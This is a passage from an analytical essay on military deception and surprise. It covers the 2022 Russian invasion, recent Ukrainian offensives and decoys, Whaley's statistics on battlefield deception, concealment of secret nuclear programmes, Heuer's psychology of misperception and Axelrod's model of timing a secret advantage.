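The Russian government could not hide a force of this size, so it used the cover story that the troops were on exercises, some of them in Belarus. On 15 February the defence ministry announced that some units were returning to base, and released film of armoured vehicles leaving Crimea by train. American officials responded that Russia had instead added as many as 7,000 troops. Belarus extended the exercise on the day it was due to end, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

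The United States and Britain published much of what they believed Moscow was planning. In January 2022 the British government named a Ukrainian politician who it said Russia was considering to lead a puppet government. In February American officials said Russia had a plan to film a staged attack and use it as a pretext for war. They gave reporters little evidence, because doing so could have exposed their sources.

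French and German intelligence still doubted that a full invasion was coming, and President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine complained that talk of war was causing panic. General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of defence staff, said afterwards that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

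The doubters had some good reasons. The previous build-up had ended peacefully. In December Russia had published demands that NATO pull back its forces, and it would have wanted a large army on the border even if it only meant to bargain over them. The force looked too small to occupy a country of about 40 million people. The American and British governments had also been confident, and wrong, about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

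In late January 2022 American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border, though a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied the report. Such a move was better evidence of intent than more photographs of tanks, because donated blood keeps for only a few weeks and a government that was bluffing had little reason to send it.

Burkhard's services made much the same mistake as Sherman Kent's analysts had over Cuba. They correctly judged how much an invasion would hurt Russia, but wrongly assumed that Putin saw this too. Russia's assurances encouraged a mistake the services were already making.

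Russian deception seems to have done more to hide where the main attack would come. Ukrainian commanders expected it in the east. The Ukrainian general Mykhailo Zabrodskyi and researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute, later estimated that the Russians had a twelve-to-one advantage north of Kyiv. The secrecy also hurt the Russian army, because many units learned they were going to war a day or less beforehand and went in badly prepared.

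### Three Ukrainian surprises

In the summer of 2022 Ukrainian officials talked openly about retaking Kherson, in the south, and Russia moved some of its best units there. Ukraine attacked near Kherson on 29 August. On 6 September it also attacked in the Kharkiv region, in the north-east, where the Russian line was thin, and within a week its commander-in-chief reported that it had recovered more than 3,000 square kilometres. The southern offensive was a real attack, and Ukraine recaptured Kherson that November, although a Ukrainian special forces spokesman called the offensive a big disinformation operation. Some Russian military bloggers had noticed Ukrainian troops gathering in the Kharkiv region, so the Russian command may have lacked reserves as much as warning.

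Ukrainian troops entered the Russian region of Kursk on 6 August 2024. Ryan and Singer (2025) write in *The Future of Deception in War* that Ukraine had encouraged both Russia and its own allies to believe that it could not mount an offensive on any scale. This was plausible because the Ukrainian army had been retreating in the east for months. However, according to captured documents that the Guardian reported, Russian officers near the border had been warning of an incursion since January, and in June they named the town of Sudzha, which Ukraine took in August, as a likely target.

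In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases without massing forces. It used 117 small drones, smuggled into Russia in what Defense One's *Ukraine and the future of deception in war* (2025) calls "ordinary-looking cargo trucks". One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Satellites soon photographed the wrecked aircraft, but a photograph of the trucks before the attack would have shown only ordinary traffic.

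### How visible the front has become

Drones have made it much harder to assemble forces near the front. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), by May 2026 neither side could mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres of the front line. Most Russian attacks consisted of one to three men trying to slip between Ukrainian positions.

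The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that hiding a large force is now nearly impossible. In RUSI's *How to fight in ‘hell’* (2025), Jack Watling says that networks and sensors have made surprise difficult, while the accompanying article calls an unexpected attack almost impossible. Watling's wording is safer, since the Institute for the Study of War describes the battlefield as only "partially transparent". The French research institute Ifri (2024) uses the plural "transparencies" because some domains of war are much easier to observe than others.

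The two sides also disperse because drones can destroy whatever they find. Even a commander who thinks he could hide his tanks for a few hours may keep them 30 kilometres back rather than risk losing them. As a result, there have been few large concentrations since 2023 from which to judge whether an army could hide one.

Ryan accepts that armies see more than ever, but argues that they do not necessarily understand what they see. Mihaely (2026), in *Ukraine*, makes a similar point about intentions. The events of 2022 support both arguments, but the surprise that year came at the start of a war, when the invasion still depended on one man's decision. A secret offensive in the fifth year of fighting is a harder test of whether surprise is still possible.

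### Operation Vivaldi

In 2026 Ukraine kept an offensive out of the news for more than three months. Freedman's *Operation Vivaldi* (2026) dates the preparations to March and the first serious fighting, near Lyman in the Donetsk region, to late spring. The Ukrainian corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, announced the offensive on 15 September. Two weeks earlier Putin had announced the capture of Sviatohirsk, a town that even official Ukrainian maps placed at least ten kilometres behind the Ukrainian line.

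Amateur analysts had noticed the offensive much sooner. Zoh (2026), in *Yak rosiian poshyly v durni* ("How the Russians were made fools of"), writes that in early June Clément Molin, in France, saw traces of Russian glide bombs near the village of Nove in satellite images. Russian aircraft do not bomb areas held by their own infantry, so he inferred that Ukrainians were there. Other Western volunteers, who map the front from soldiers' photographs and videos, confirmed this and then stopped publishing updates on the area. Their silence and Molin's helped keep the offensive out of the news. According to Zoh, the best-known Russian map-makers missed the change because they do little checking of their own. UNITED24 Media's *A Transparent Battlefield?* describes Molin as a 20-year-old student with no formal training in military analysis.

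This cannot be the whole explanation. Zoh takes the story from a blogger who raises money for the Ukrainian army and enjoys mocking the Russians. The Russian General Staff had its own satellites and two armies in the area, which must have known they were under attack. More likely, the armies' commanders hid the bad news. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian milbloggers blame false reports as Ukraine advances near Lyman* (2026) describes Russian military bloggers arguing over how much damage false reports had done. These reports came from Russian officers deceiving their own superiors, not from Ukraine. Zoh suggests that Ukrainian planners counted on this habit, which would make this a case of reflexive control.

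Biletskyi also claims to have misled the Russians about the main attack. In a statement that Revishvili (2026) published in *Must-read*, he says that they expected it to run from Shandryholove to Zelena Dolyna and wasted their reserves on counterattacks there, while the main attack came at Nove. He said this while the operation was still under way, and a commander has good reason to describe a secondary attack with heavy losses as a ruse. Even if the attack on Shandryholove did mislead the Russians, it involved hard fighting. Terajima (2026) reports in *How Ukraine outmaneuvered Russian troops in Operation Vivaldi* that the soldiers had to cross a minefield and a river to reach the village. Two of the first three groups set off mines and turned back, and the village took more than a month to capture.

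Ukraine also attacked the Russians' ability to see, a kind of denial that requires far more force than camouflage does. *An Overture to Victory* (Rose, 2026) credits the success largely to two additional drone brigades, which helped cut Russian supply routes and deprive Russian drone crews of parts and power. The Ukrainian corps says it killed many operators from Rubicon, Russia's elite drone unit, and that Russia withdrew the rest from the sector.

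Zelensky put the recovered area at 125 square kilometres on 30 September, although Rose had written of up to 250 a week earlier. Terajima gives 277 square kilometres and 16 villages by 14 October. The corps released its results in stages, which may explain part of the difference. Even the largest figure is less than a tenth of what Ukraine reported recovering around Kharkiv in a week in 2022. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s 3rd Army Corps took the lessons of the failed 2023 counteroffensive* that Ukrainian troops advanced about a kilometre at a time. Vivaldi is good evidence that an army can still hide the scale and direction of an offensive made up of many small attacks, but it provides little evidence about hiding a massed force, because the Ukrainians seem to have avoided forming one.

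### Decoys for people and machines

More surveillance also gives a deceiver more ways to get false information to the enemy. *Deception In The 21st Century* points out that many American deceptions in the Pacific during the Second World War failed because Japan lacked the reconnaissance to notice them. Drones and satellites have largely removed that problem.

Ukraine used wooden copies of American rocket launchers as decoys early in the full-scale war. In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The number comes from the side that benefited, and outsiders could not easily check it.

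Russia has used decoys on a much larger scale in the air. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes two unarmed drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar so strongly that the drone looks like an armed Shahed. Maurin says decoys make up half of the swarms launched at Ukraine, but in the report he cites, a Ukrainian air force spokesman puts the share at about 40 per cent. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand dollars. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500 each. If one of these destroys a decoy at the first attempt, the defender may well have spent less than the attacker.

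According to Intelligence Online's *Le renseignement militaire ukrainien sollicite Iceye face aux nouveaux leurres radar russes* (2026), Ukrainian military intelligence has found more false targets in its radar satellite images, which show the ground at night and through cloud. It blames a new generation of Russian decoys and has asked Iceye, the Finnish company that supplies the images, for help. A Russian manufacturer now treats the skin of its inflatable decoys to give them a believable radar signature, so analysts can no longer assume that an object is real because it appears in both a photograph and a radar image.

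Deceivers can also target software that sorts images. Ryan and Singer expect future deceivers to aim at the algorithms that support commanders as well as at the commanders themselves. Russian crews had already tried something similar by laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that the tyres made it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise the aircraft. Spiderweb's drones still hit several bombers with tyres on their wings the following year.

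Maurin, the founder of a company that makes decoys, argues that armies should plan to deceive the whole automated chain from sensor to decision. He describes the effect on classifiers as a proposal that nobody has yet demonstrated in battle. He also concedes that a classifier trained on confirmed examples of a decoy can learn to reject it, so the decoy may work only the first few times. Even then, he suggests, it would use up some of the system's capacity or an analyst's attention.

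Extra sensors help the victim as well as the deceiver. Ryan and Singer cite a principle named after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones: deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels, but more believable as the deceiver controls more of them. A dummy launcher now has to resemble a real one on camera, radar and heat sensors at the same time. The Ukrainians at Lyman kept their own soldiers quiet but could not stop Russian bombs from leaving traces that a satellite would photograph.

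Small deceptions avoid much of this difficulty because they need to work only briefly. In *Train to Lie*, published by Small Wars Journal (2026), Turner Shaw complains that the US Army hardly teaches them to small units. Maurin took part in such a deception near Pokrovsk in January 2025. His command post did not know whether Ukrainians or Russians held a trench, so he radioed for help, pretending to be in it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to search for him.

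## How often deception has succeeded

Historians write about Belorussia, Cuba and Lyman because something remarkable happened there, so cases like these cannot show how often deception works. Measuring that requires collecting a large number of operations under a fixed rule, including unremarkable ones, and counting the failures. Barton Whaley made the first serious attempt in 1969, and the best-known success rates for military deception, around nine in ten, still come from his data. States that tried to build nuclear weapons in secret have succeeded far less often. Both records have large gaps, and much of the difference in success rates may come from how long the secret had to last.

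### Whaley's battles

The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart had published a related count in 1929. He went through more than two hundred campaigns, from antiquity to the First World War, and found only six in which an army won a decisive result by directly attacking the enemy's main force. But he never published the list with his verdicts, as Whaley complained, so nobody could check them. Two of his admirers privately accused him of forcing campaigns to fit his theory.

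Whaley published his cases in *Stratagem*, with references for each. The book covers 168 battles from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. It includes 68 strategic cases of surprise, deception or both, a list he believed to be nearly complete. He chose the other 100 as examples for comparison: 47 tactical operations with surprise or deception, and 53 battles with neither.

He defined deception by the attacker's intention and surprise by the victim's failure to predict the attack, so either could occur in his data without the other. This avoided the circular reasoning that people suspected in Liddell Hart's work.

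Most of his tables cover only 67 of the 68 cases because the last, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, came too late to include. Of those 67, 49 involved both deception and surprise, 11 surprise alone and seven deception alone. Surprise therefore followed deception in 49 of 56 cases, or 88 per cent, and in 50 of 57 with Czechoslovakia included. The tactical examples are similar, with surprise in 25 of 28 deceptions.

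Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor (1962) had blamed the American surprise on true warnings getting lost among irrelevant reports. Whaley wanted to know how common such surprises were compared with those that an enemy had created through deception. He concluded, contrary to his expectations, that deception explained most strategic surprises.

He also found more or less specific warnings in every case. This doesn't count heavily against the victims, because a historian who knows when and where an attack came can usually find an earlier report of it. The same search would probably turn up warnings of attacks that never happened. But the finding suggests that secrecy alone seldom protects an operation of this size, because somebody nearly always notices something. The attacker then depends on the victim misreading it.

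Forty of the 67 cases come from the Second World War, when a few staffs repeatedly deceived the same few opponents, so the cases are hardly independent. The list also can't show how much deception helps, because Whaley included a battle only if surprise or deception had occurred. This leaves out every attack made without deception on a defender who was ready.

### The 1980 figures

In April 1980 the CIA-sponsored report *Deception Maxims* used 232 engagements to test traditional advice about deception. These are almost certainly the 232 battles, from 20 wars, in the enlarged database Whaley had drafted the year before, so the report is a second analysis of his coding and not an independent check on it.

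| Engagements | Surprise | No surprise | Share with surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison: all deceptions | 123 | 8 | 94% |
| Deception fitted the victim's preconceptions | 106 | 4 | 96% |
| Deception did not fit them | 17 | 4 | 81% |
| Second comparison: with deception | 129 | 9 | 93% |
| Without deception | 27 | 59 | 31% |
| After a false alert | 24 | 2 | 92% |
| No false alert | 132 | 66 | 67% |

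The first comparison covers 131 deceptions and the second 138, most likely because the first required a judgement about what the victim already believed, and for seven deceptions the sources did not give enough evidence to make one. The second comparison covers 224 of the 232 engagements, presumably because the coders lacked some other fact about the remaining eight.

Deception succeeded more often when the false story agreed with the victim's beliefs, as most theorists of deception would expect. If agreement made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in 44. The result is suggestive, but it depends on only eight failures, and moving two of them from one group to the other would shrink the gap from 15 percentage points to five. The coders also knew how each battle had turned out, which may have made them more likely to conclude that a deceived general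 had been inclined to believe the story.

Attackers achieved surprise in 24 of the 26 engagements where the victim had already braced for an attack that did not come, compared with 132 of the 198 without such a false alert. Victims may have stopped heeding warnings after a false alert, but deception could also explain the difference. If all 26 engagements also involved deception, the general rate of surprise for deceptions would predict surprise in about 24 of them even if the false alerts had no effect. The totals do not show how many engagements involved both.

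Whaley's 1969 data provide weak support for the crying-wolf idea. Attackers postponed about 44 per cent of the 162 operations that had a fixed date, and a postponement can turn a correct warning into a false alert. Attackers who moved the date earlier or later achieved surprise in 53 of 79 cases, compared with 48 of 83 for those who apparently kept to it. The difference is small, and Whaley treated an attack as on time whenever he had no information about its schedule.

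The data also changed oddly between the two studies. In 1969 Whaley had ten deceptions without surprise, counting both levels, and 30 surprises without deception. By 1980 the database had grown by 64 battles, but those counts had fallen to nine and 27. If the new set contains the old one, somebody must have reclassified or dropped some battles, and both decreases make deception look more effective. New evidence may well have justified the changes. The British and American governments began opening their files on wartime deception soon after Whaley finished the first study, and those files could easily have shown that some apparent accidents were planned.

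### What the counts leave out

In the summer of 1943 the Allies pretended to prepare landings near Boulogne, in Brittany and in Norway. They called the plan Operation Cockade and hoped it would hold German divisions in the west and draw the German air force into battle over the Channel. In September a fleet sailed towards Boulogne and turned back. The Germans took little notice and went on moving divisions out of France.

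The 1980 figures omit Cockade because no battle followed it. *Deception Maxims* states in a footnote that the data exclude such operations. Whaley's earlier inventory includes a few of them, such as Germany's pretence, kept up from late 1940, that it still planned to invade Britain, but it also omits Cockade. Whaley could include only cases he knew about, and historians write less about a dummy fleet that nobody reacted to than about a successful ambush.

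Nobody knows how many similar failures are missing. If there were 60, the rate in the first comparison would fall from 123 of 131 to 123 of 191, or 64 per cent. Sixty is an arbitrary number, but it is only one a year from 1914 to 1973, a period in which armies fought 20 wars. Some of the missing operations must have succeeded, which would push the rate back up. Others were never attempted because the planners saw that the enemy was not fooled, and whether to count those is debatable.

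Whaley's search method may also have inflated the rate. About halfway through the research he adopted a rule: "Whenever some source reports surprise, look closely for deception". This was a sensible way to find deceptions, and he needed it because only six of his cases had come to him already labelled as deception. But it is a lopsided way to measure how often deception succeeded. If he looked less hard at battles where the defender was ready, he would have missed some of the deceptions that failed.

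How much this matters depends on how the figures are used. In the second comparison, 59 battles had neither deception nor surprise. If 20 of them involved a failed deception that Whaley overlooked, surprise would follow deception in 129 of 158 cases, or 82 per cent, and would occur without it in 27 of 66, or 41 per cent. Deception would still look very useful. The two rates would become equal only if he had overlooked a failed deception in about 47 of the 59, which is hard to believe. Adding omitted operations like Cockade could also make the rates equal, but only if there were roughly 270 such failures.

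The finding that surprise is much more common with deception than without it is fairly robust, but the figures of nine in ten with deception and 31 per cent without it are less reliable. In 1969 Whaley chose his battles without surprise as examples, and a historian could make the 31 per cent figure as low as he liked by adding more of the hopeless frontal attacks of the First World War.

The gap also does not prove that deception caused the surprise. Among attacks whose starting hour Whaley knew, 49 of the 58 launched between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. achieved surprise, compared with 44 of the 73 launched at other times. Commanders who use deception probably also move by night and tell few people the plan, and in a simple count, any surprise those precautions produce is attributed to deception. In Belorussia, one of Whaley's cases, the German High Command had concluded that the Soviet offensive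 would come in the south before the Soviet dummies were in place.

The same case shows that a yes-or-no verdict on surprise can be crude, since the German Ninth Army came close to the right date while its superiors looked elsewhere. Whaley admitted in 2007 that he had never been comfortable with his measure and thought that surprise was probably never total or entirely absent. He also regretted that nobody had tried to replicate the study. The measure fits deceptions with other aims even worse. Cockade was meant to make the Germans expect an attack, so "surprise" would not have described the result even if the operation had worked perfectly.

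### Secret nuclear programmes

Most of the attackers Whaley studied had to mislead an enemy for days or weeks. A government that wants to build a nuclear weapon in secret has to hide uranium plants, laboratories and several thousand employees for years. Scholars have used two methods to measure how well this secrecy works, checking intelligence agencies' estimates from the time and following the states that tried to hide their programs.

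The checks on the estimates contradict each other. In *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of their study of American intelligence, the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to acquire nuclear weapons. They concluded that the United States had overestimated these programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or assessed them correctly, mainly for policy reasons. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, a 2010 article about Montgomery's research, reports nine overestimates, including those for Libya, North Korea and Iran.

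Alex Bollfrass spent several years in the archives comparing American, British and German estimates from the Cold War. By his calculations, summarised in Good Authority, the American and British agencies were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong in half of their estimates. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates, with Iraq in 2002 a major exception.

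They counted different things, which probably explains much of this. Montgomery and Mount judged the American record on each state, so a single prominent mistake could decide the verdict on a country. Bollfrass calculated the share of estimates that were correct. Agencies write about the same countries year after year, and many of those judgements are easy. If one country in ten is working on a bomb, an analyst who always answers "no" will be right 90 per cent of the time but never find a programme.

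This makes overall accuracy a poor guide to how well agencies detect secrets. It also affects the figures in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021), which collected close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80 per cent of those he could test were correct. The change over time is more informative. The assessments were very inaccurate in the late 1950s and very accurate in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to analysts learning from their early failures. However, judging whether a government wants nuclear weapons is a different task from finding where it is making them.

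Another difficulty is that a scholar can count a warning as a false alarm merely because no one has yet uncovered what was hidden. In 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Koch, writing eight years later, called that assessment dubious and treated it as an example of policy distorting intelligence. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern enrichment plant that they said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The plant does not prove that the 2002 assessment was right about the size or progress of the work.

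Bollfrass also found that stricter inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency tended to go with more accurate estimates, even where inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites. He thinks that the inspectors' presence makes secret work harder to hide. That may be true on average, though Iraq ran a large hidden programme while inspectors visited its declared reactors. Diplomatic promises also improved estimates, because analysts noticed which restrictions a government refused to accept.

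Two of his results are less intuitive. Agencies judged large and complex programmes less accurately than small ones, especially where a country also produced nuclear energy. A large programme gives analysts more activities to interpret and more innocent explanations to consider, even though it should be easier to notice. Imports did not make programmes easier to assess. For example, British and American intelligence had watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from early in his career as a smuggler of nuclear equipment and still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

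The political scientist Vipin Narang took the second approach and followed the states themselves. In a review of Narang's book *Seeking The Bomb*, Switzer (2024) writes that ten states have tried to build nuclear weapons in secret and only South Africa succeeded. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang says that "most get caught along the way" and gives Libya, Iraq and Syria as examples. Even South Africa's program was partly exposed in 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted its underground test site in the Kalahari desert and the resulting protests stopped the test. The government still went on to build six bombs, which it announced only in 1993, after dismantling them.

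Narang's rate of one in ten is far below Whaley's nine in ten, but it partly depends on how he categorises the cases. He puts Israel, Pakistan and North Korea in a separate group because a great power sheltered them while they worked. All three also concealed a good deal, and counting them as hiders would raise the success rate to four of 13, or 31 per cent. They could reasonably be left out because their protectors often knew enough to object and chose not to. If so, their success is evidence of the value of a protector as well as of the difficulty of hiding.

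Narang's figure is a good measure of how rarely hiding a programme has led to a bomb, but an imperfect measure of how often foreigners found out, because governments also gave up over money, politics or bad engineering. Iraq counts as a failure, although American intelligence missed most of its work until after the 1991 war, and it might have finished a bomb if it had not invaded Kuwait. A state that started a programme in secret, lost interest and destroyed the records would not be counted at all.

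### Which record to use

Time alone could produce a difference in success rates as large as the one between battles and nuclear programmes, so governments hiding nuclear programmes need not have been worse at deception than generals. If a secret has a 1.9 per cent chance of exposure each month, it has about a 94 per cent chance of surviving for three months and about a 10 per cent chance of surviving for ten years (0.981³ ≈ 0.94 and 0.981¹²⁰ ≈ 0.10). These figures match the two success rates partly by luck, because nobody has measured the monthly risk and it certainly varies.

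Secrecy about an attack also fails differently from secrecy about a weapons laboratory. An attack can still succeed after considerable exposure if the enemy does not believe the reports or cannot move his reserves in time, and the secret no longer matters once the attack begins. A laboratory has to remain unrecognised while analysts re-examine old photographs, defectors come forward and inspectors ask for another visit. But finding it may change nothing. In 1980 American agencies thought a Soviet violation at Sverdlovsk highly probable, and the biological weapons programme continued for another decade.

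Whaley's battles suggest that an attacker can usually mislead a wary opponent about where or when he will strike, at least when he goes through with the attack. A planner deciding whether to attempt a deception needs a lower figure, because Whaley's count leaves out many attempts that came to nothing. Narang's ten states are a better guide to the chances of building a forbidden weapon over several years without a powerful protector, though ten is a small sample.

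These figures do not give the probability that a particular accusation is true. Calculating it would require separate rates for missed programmes and false alarms, and an estimate of how many states were hiding something. Bollfrass's 90 per cent combines all of these, so it should not reassure anyone assessing a single alarming report about one building.

Some secrets fall between the two groups. Foreigners knew that India had worked on nuclear explosives for decades, so in 1998 it needed to hide only the last preparations for a test. Its task was more like a general's than Iraq's. A state that does most of its work openly and keeps the forbidden step short could likewise have much better odds than Narang's figure implies.

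## Why deception works and how analysts try to detect it

Whaley found warnings in every strategic case he studied. The victims of deception usually had true reports but misread or dismissed them. Psychologists and intelligence officers can explain fairly well why people do this, but have had less success preventing it, because most of the obvious remedies also make analysts doubt true reports.

### Magruder's principle

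In April 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate general John Magruder held a line at Yorktown, Virginia, with about 13,000 men against a Union army several times as large. He marched the same troops in and out of view so that they looked like a stream of reinforcements. The Union commander, George McClellan, habitually overestimated Confederate numbers and began a month-long siege. American deception specialists later gave the name "Magruder's principle" to the idea that it is generally easier to strengthen an opponent's existing belief than to change it.

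The Allies used the principle before the Normandy landings of 1944. Hitler and almost all his senior military advisers expected an invasion near Calais, and the Allies knew this from intercepted German messages. Allied planners therefore invented an army in south-east England, opposite Calais.

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, argues that deceptions that reinforce a victim's existing beliefs seldom fail, because the victim will explain away most contrary evidence, including security leaks. In an extreme example he gives, British intelligence controlled a number of German agents during the Second World War and tried to discredit one of them to make the others look more trustworthy. The Germans continued to believe in him however blatantly he behaved.

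A drawback of the principle is that the attacker has to do something the enemy doesn't expect, and the enemy often has good reasons for not expecting it. Normandy was a longer sea crossing than Calais, and the marshes of Belorussia were poor terrain for tanks. The principle also makes it hard to measure how much a deception contributed. If McClellan already thought he was outnumbered, he might have dug in without Magruder's parade.

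Sometimes a deceiver must change the victim's mind. Heuer advises starting with evidence too strong for the victim to ignore, then quickly following it with more. The victim may miss small early clues or forget them before the most dramatic one arrives, which is a risk for the many planners who prefer to save that one for last.

Whaley's own theory depends more on the number of choices the victim sees. An attacker with one obvious objective can hope for surprise only if the enemy overlooks it. A second plausible objective gives the enemy only even odds of guessing correctly. Each further objective adds less uncertainty and requires more planning and dummies. Whaley considers it most elegant to offer the victim two choices and make him pick the wrong one, but in practice he recommends adding a third because the victim may never notice the bait.

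### How expectations shape perception

Heuer, who had worked for the CIA, used experimental psychology to look for the causes of intelligence failure. *Perception*, a chapter of his later book, describes an experiment in which people saw playing cards flashed briefly on a screen. Some of the spades were red and some of the hearts black. People recognised the normal cards faster and more accurately. They got better at recognising the trick cards once they knew about them, but never did as well as with the normal ones. People need more evidence to recognise something unexpected than something expected, even when they know it might appear.

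Analysts work in conditions that make this worse. In another experiment, people who first saw a badly blurred picture had more trouble recognising it when it became clearer. An analyst typically starts on a problem when the evidence is least clear, so Heuer thinks a policymaker who comes to it later may see it more accurately. The evidence also arrives in small pieces, none of which is enough to overturn the existing view. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, an American inquiry found that analysts had been comparing each day's reports with the previous day's and had not reviewed all the reports together.

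People also handle doubtful evidence badly. Heuer reports that they tend to simply decide whether to trust a source, then treat what they have accepted as certain. If a conclusion requires four independent reports to be true, and each is 80 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 41 per cent (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). An analyst who has accepted each report as reliable will be much more confident than that.

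False beliefs can outlast the evidence for them. Experimenters asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them scores unrelated to their performance. Even after learning this, people given high scores still thought they were good at the task. Heuer infers that a double agent's reports may keep influencing a government after it has found out whom he works for.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, and Heuer admits that it is hard to prove that a particular bias caused a particular historical mistake. He informally repeated several experiments with intelligence analysts and got similar results, which supports his argument a little. The German dismissal of the build-up near Rogachev in 1944 fits his account, but the German analysts also had experience of Soviet sham armies, so perceptual bias was not the only cause of their mistake.

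### Conditioning and feedback

A deceiver can also create the expectation he needs, if he has time. In early 1942 the Germans wanted to bring three large warships home from the French port of Brest through the English Channel. Over several weeks they gradually increased their jamming of British coastal radar, and the radar operators blamed the weather for the interference. When the ships sailed on 12 February, the British took hours to realise what was happening.

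Repeated alarms can have the same effect. Israel partly mobilised in the spring of 1973, at considerable expense, when Egypt seemed about to attack but did not. President Anwar Sadat may really have been considering an attack that May, but whether or not the alarm was a trick, it made Israeli commanders more reluctant to mobilise again. In October the Egyptian army passed off its final preparations as an exercise. Heuer notes that officers whose job is to watch for an attack tend to overestimate its likelihood, and that a few false alarms can counteract this.

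Deceivers also misjudge their audience. After months of meetings about a false story, planners know what each clue is supposed to mean, and Heuer warns that they easily forget that the enemy does not. The victim has other worries and other information, and may miss a clue. A deceiver therefore needs feedback on what the victim has noticed and believed. The British could see in deciphered German messages which of their stories had reached German headquarters, but the Soviet fronts of 1944 had no such source.

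Feedback can mislead the deceiver, because a victim who discovers the deception can pretend to be fooled. People can also supply feedback without knowing it, as American diplomats did in 1995 when their protests showed India what the satellites had seen. Similarly, Wirtz writes in *Strategic Denial and Deception* that diplomats, academics and business travellers carry deceivers' false information convincingly because they seem to have come across it by accident.

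### The captured plans

Whaley found ten cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. Five sets were forgeries and five were real plans that had leaked. According to Heuer's summary, the victims believed all five forgeries and dismissed four of the five real plans as fakes, so they misjudged nine of the ten.

If the victims had been equally likely to believe genuine and fake plans, a result this lopsided would still occur by chance about one time in 42. The bigger problem is that Whaley's strategic list would often have left out battles in which a defender captured a real plan, believed it and prepared for the attack, because those battles would have involved neither surprise nor deception. The ten cases therefore cannot show how often armies dismiss genuine plans.

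A forged plan is easy to mistake for a real one because a forger designs his plan to look plausible to the enemy, whereas a general who wants surprise designs a real plan to look unlikely. If the enemy obtains both documents, the forgery may well fit his existing beliefs better than the real plan does.

Suspicion of deception can do as much harm as trust. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely a trick to cover another attack. He came that month, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979. Heuer suspects that such mistakes are common and that historians write about them less often than about successful deceptions.

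### When to use a secret advantage

A double agent who tells one important lie will probably never be believed again, so his controllers have to decide which lie is worth losing him for. Axelrod (1979) analyzes this choice mathematically in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*. His analysis applies equally to a broken cipher, a new weapon or a routine that an army can suddenly abandon, because each loses most of its value once the enemy has seen it used.

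Axelrod illustrates the problem with a dice game in which waiting for a higher roll helps only up to a point. On each throw, the player can either collect twice the number rolled, in dollars, and stop, or pay the number rolled and throw again. On average, a player who stops at the first throw wins $7, one who waits for a three or higher wins $8.25, and one who waits for a six loses $3.

*Deception Maxims* used the model to argue that planners should save their best assets. In a simple version, the stake in each period is either low (L) or, with probability p, high (H). Using the asset earns twice the current stake and destroys it. Holding it back costs the current stake, because a double agent, for example, has to give the enemy true information to keep his trust. A gain one period later is worth only a fraction w of the same gain now. If the owner waits for a high stake, the asset's value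 V is

V = 2pH + (1 − p)(−L + wV), which gives V = [2pH − (1 − p)L] / [1 − (1 − p)w].

Suppose the stake is 1 nine times in ten and 20 one time in ten, and the discount rate is 5 per cent, so w is 0.95. Waiting for the high stake is worth (4 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.855), or about 21.4. Using the asset at the first opportunity is worth twice the average stake of 2.9, or 5.8. Waiting is better unless the asset loses nearly half its value between one opportunity and the next.

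When the stake is 1, a patient deceiver behaves exactly like an honest partner, so an opponent's good conduct at low stakes is hardly any evidence of how he will behave at high ones. An observer who watches for ten periods has about a one in three chance of never seeing a high stake (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Axelrod concludes that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large. He suggests in a footnote that treaties can reduce this danger by dividing their obligations into stages of roughly equal importance, so that cheating is not especially rewarding at any one stage.

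Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, later applied the model to secret ways of breaking into computers. They separated the chance that such a method survives being used, which they call stealth, from the chance that it survives lying idle, which they call persistence. With P for persistence, S for stealth and G for the average gain when the stake reaches the chosen threshold T, their formula is

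V = Pr(s ≥ T)(G + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))wPV.

High persistence favours waiting, while high stealth favours using the method earlier. In one example, stakes range from one to six and stealth is half of persistence. The owner should then act at any stake if persistence is 10 per cent, but wait for a stake of at least four if it is 100 per cent.

The model is better for advising governments than for predicting what they will do. Axelrod and Iliev say that it fits Iran's hurried cyber attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, because the Iranians presumably thought the stakes were high. But the main evidence for this is the attack itself. A government may also use an asset early because a minister wants results, or keep it until it is worthless.

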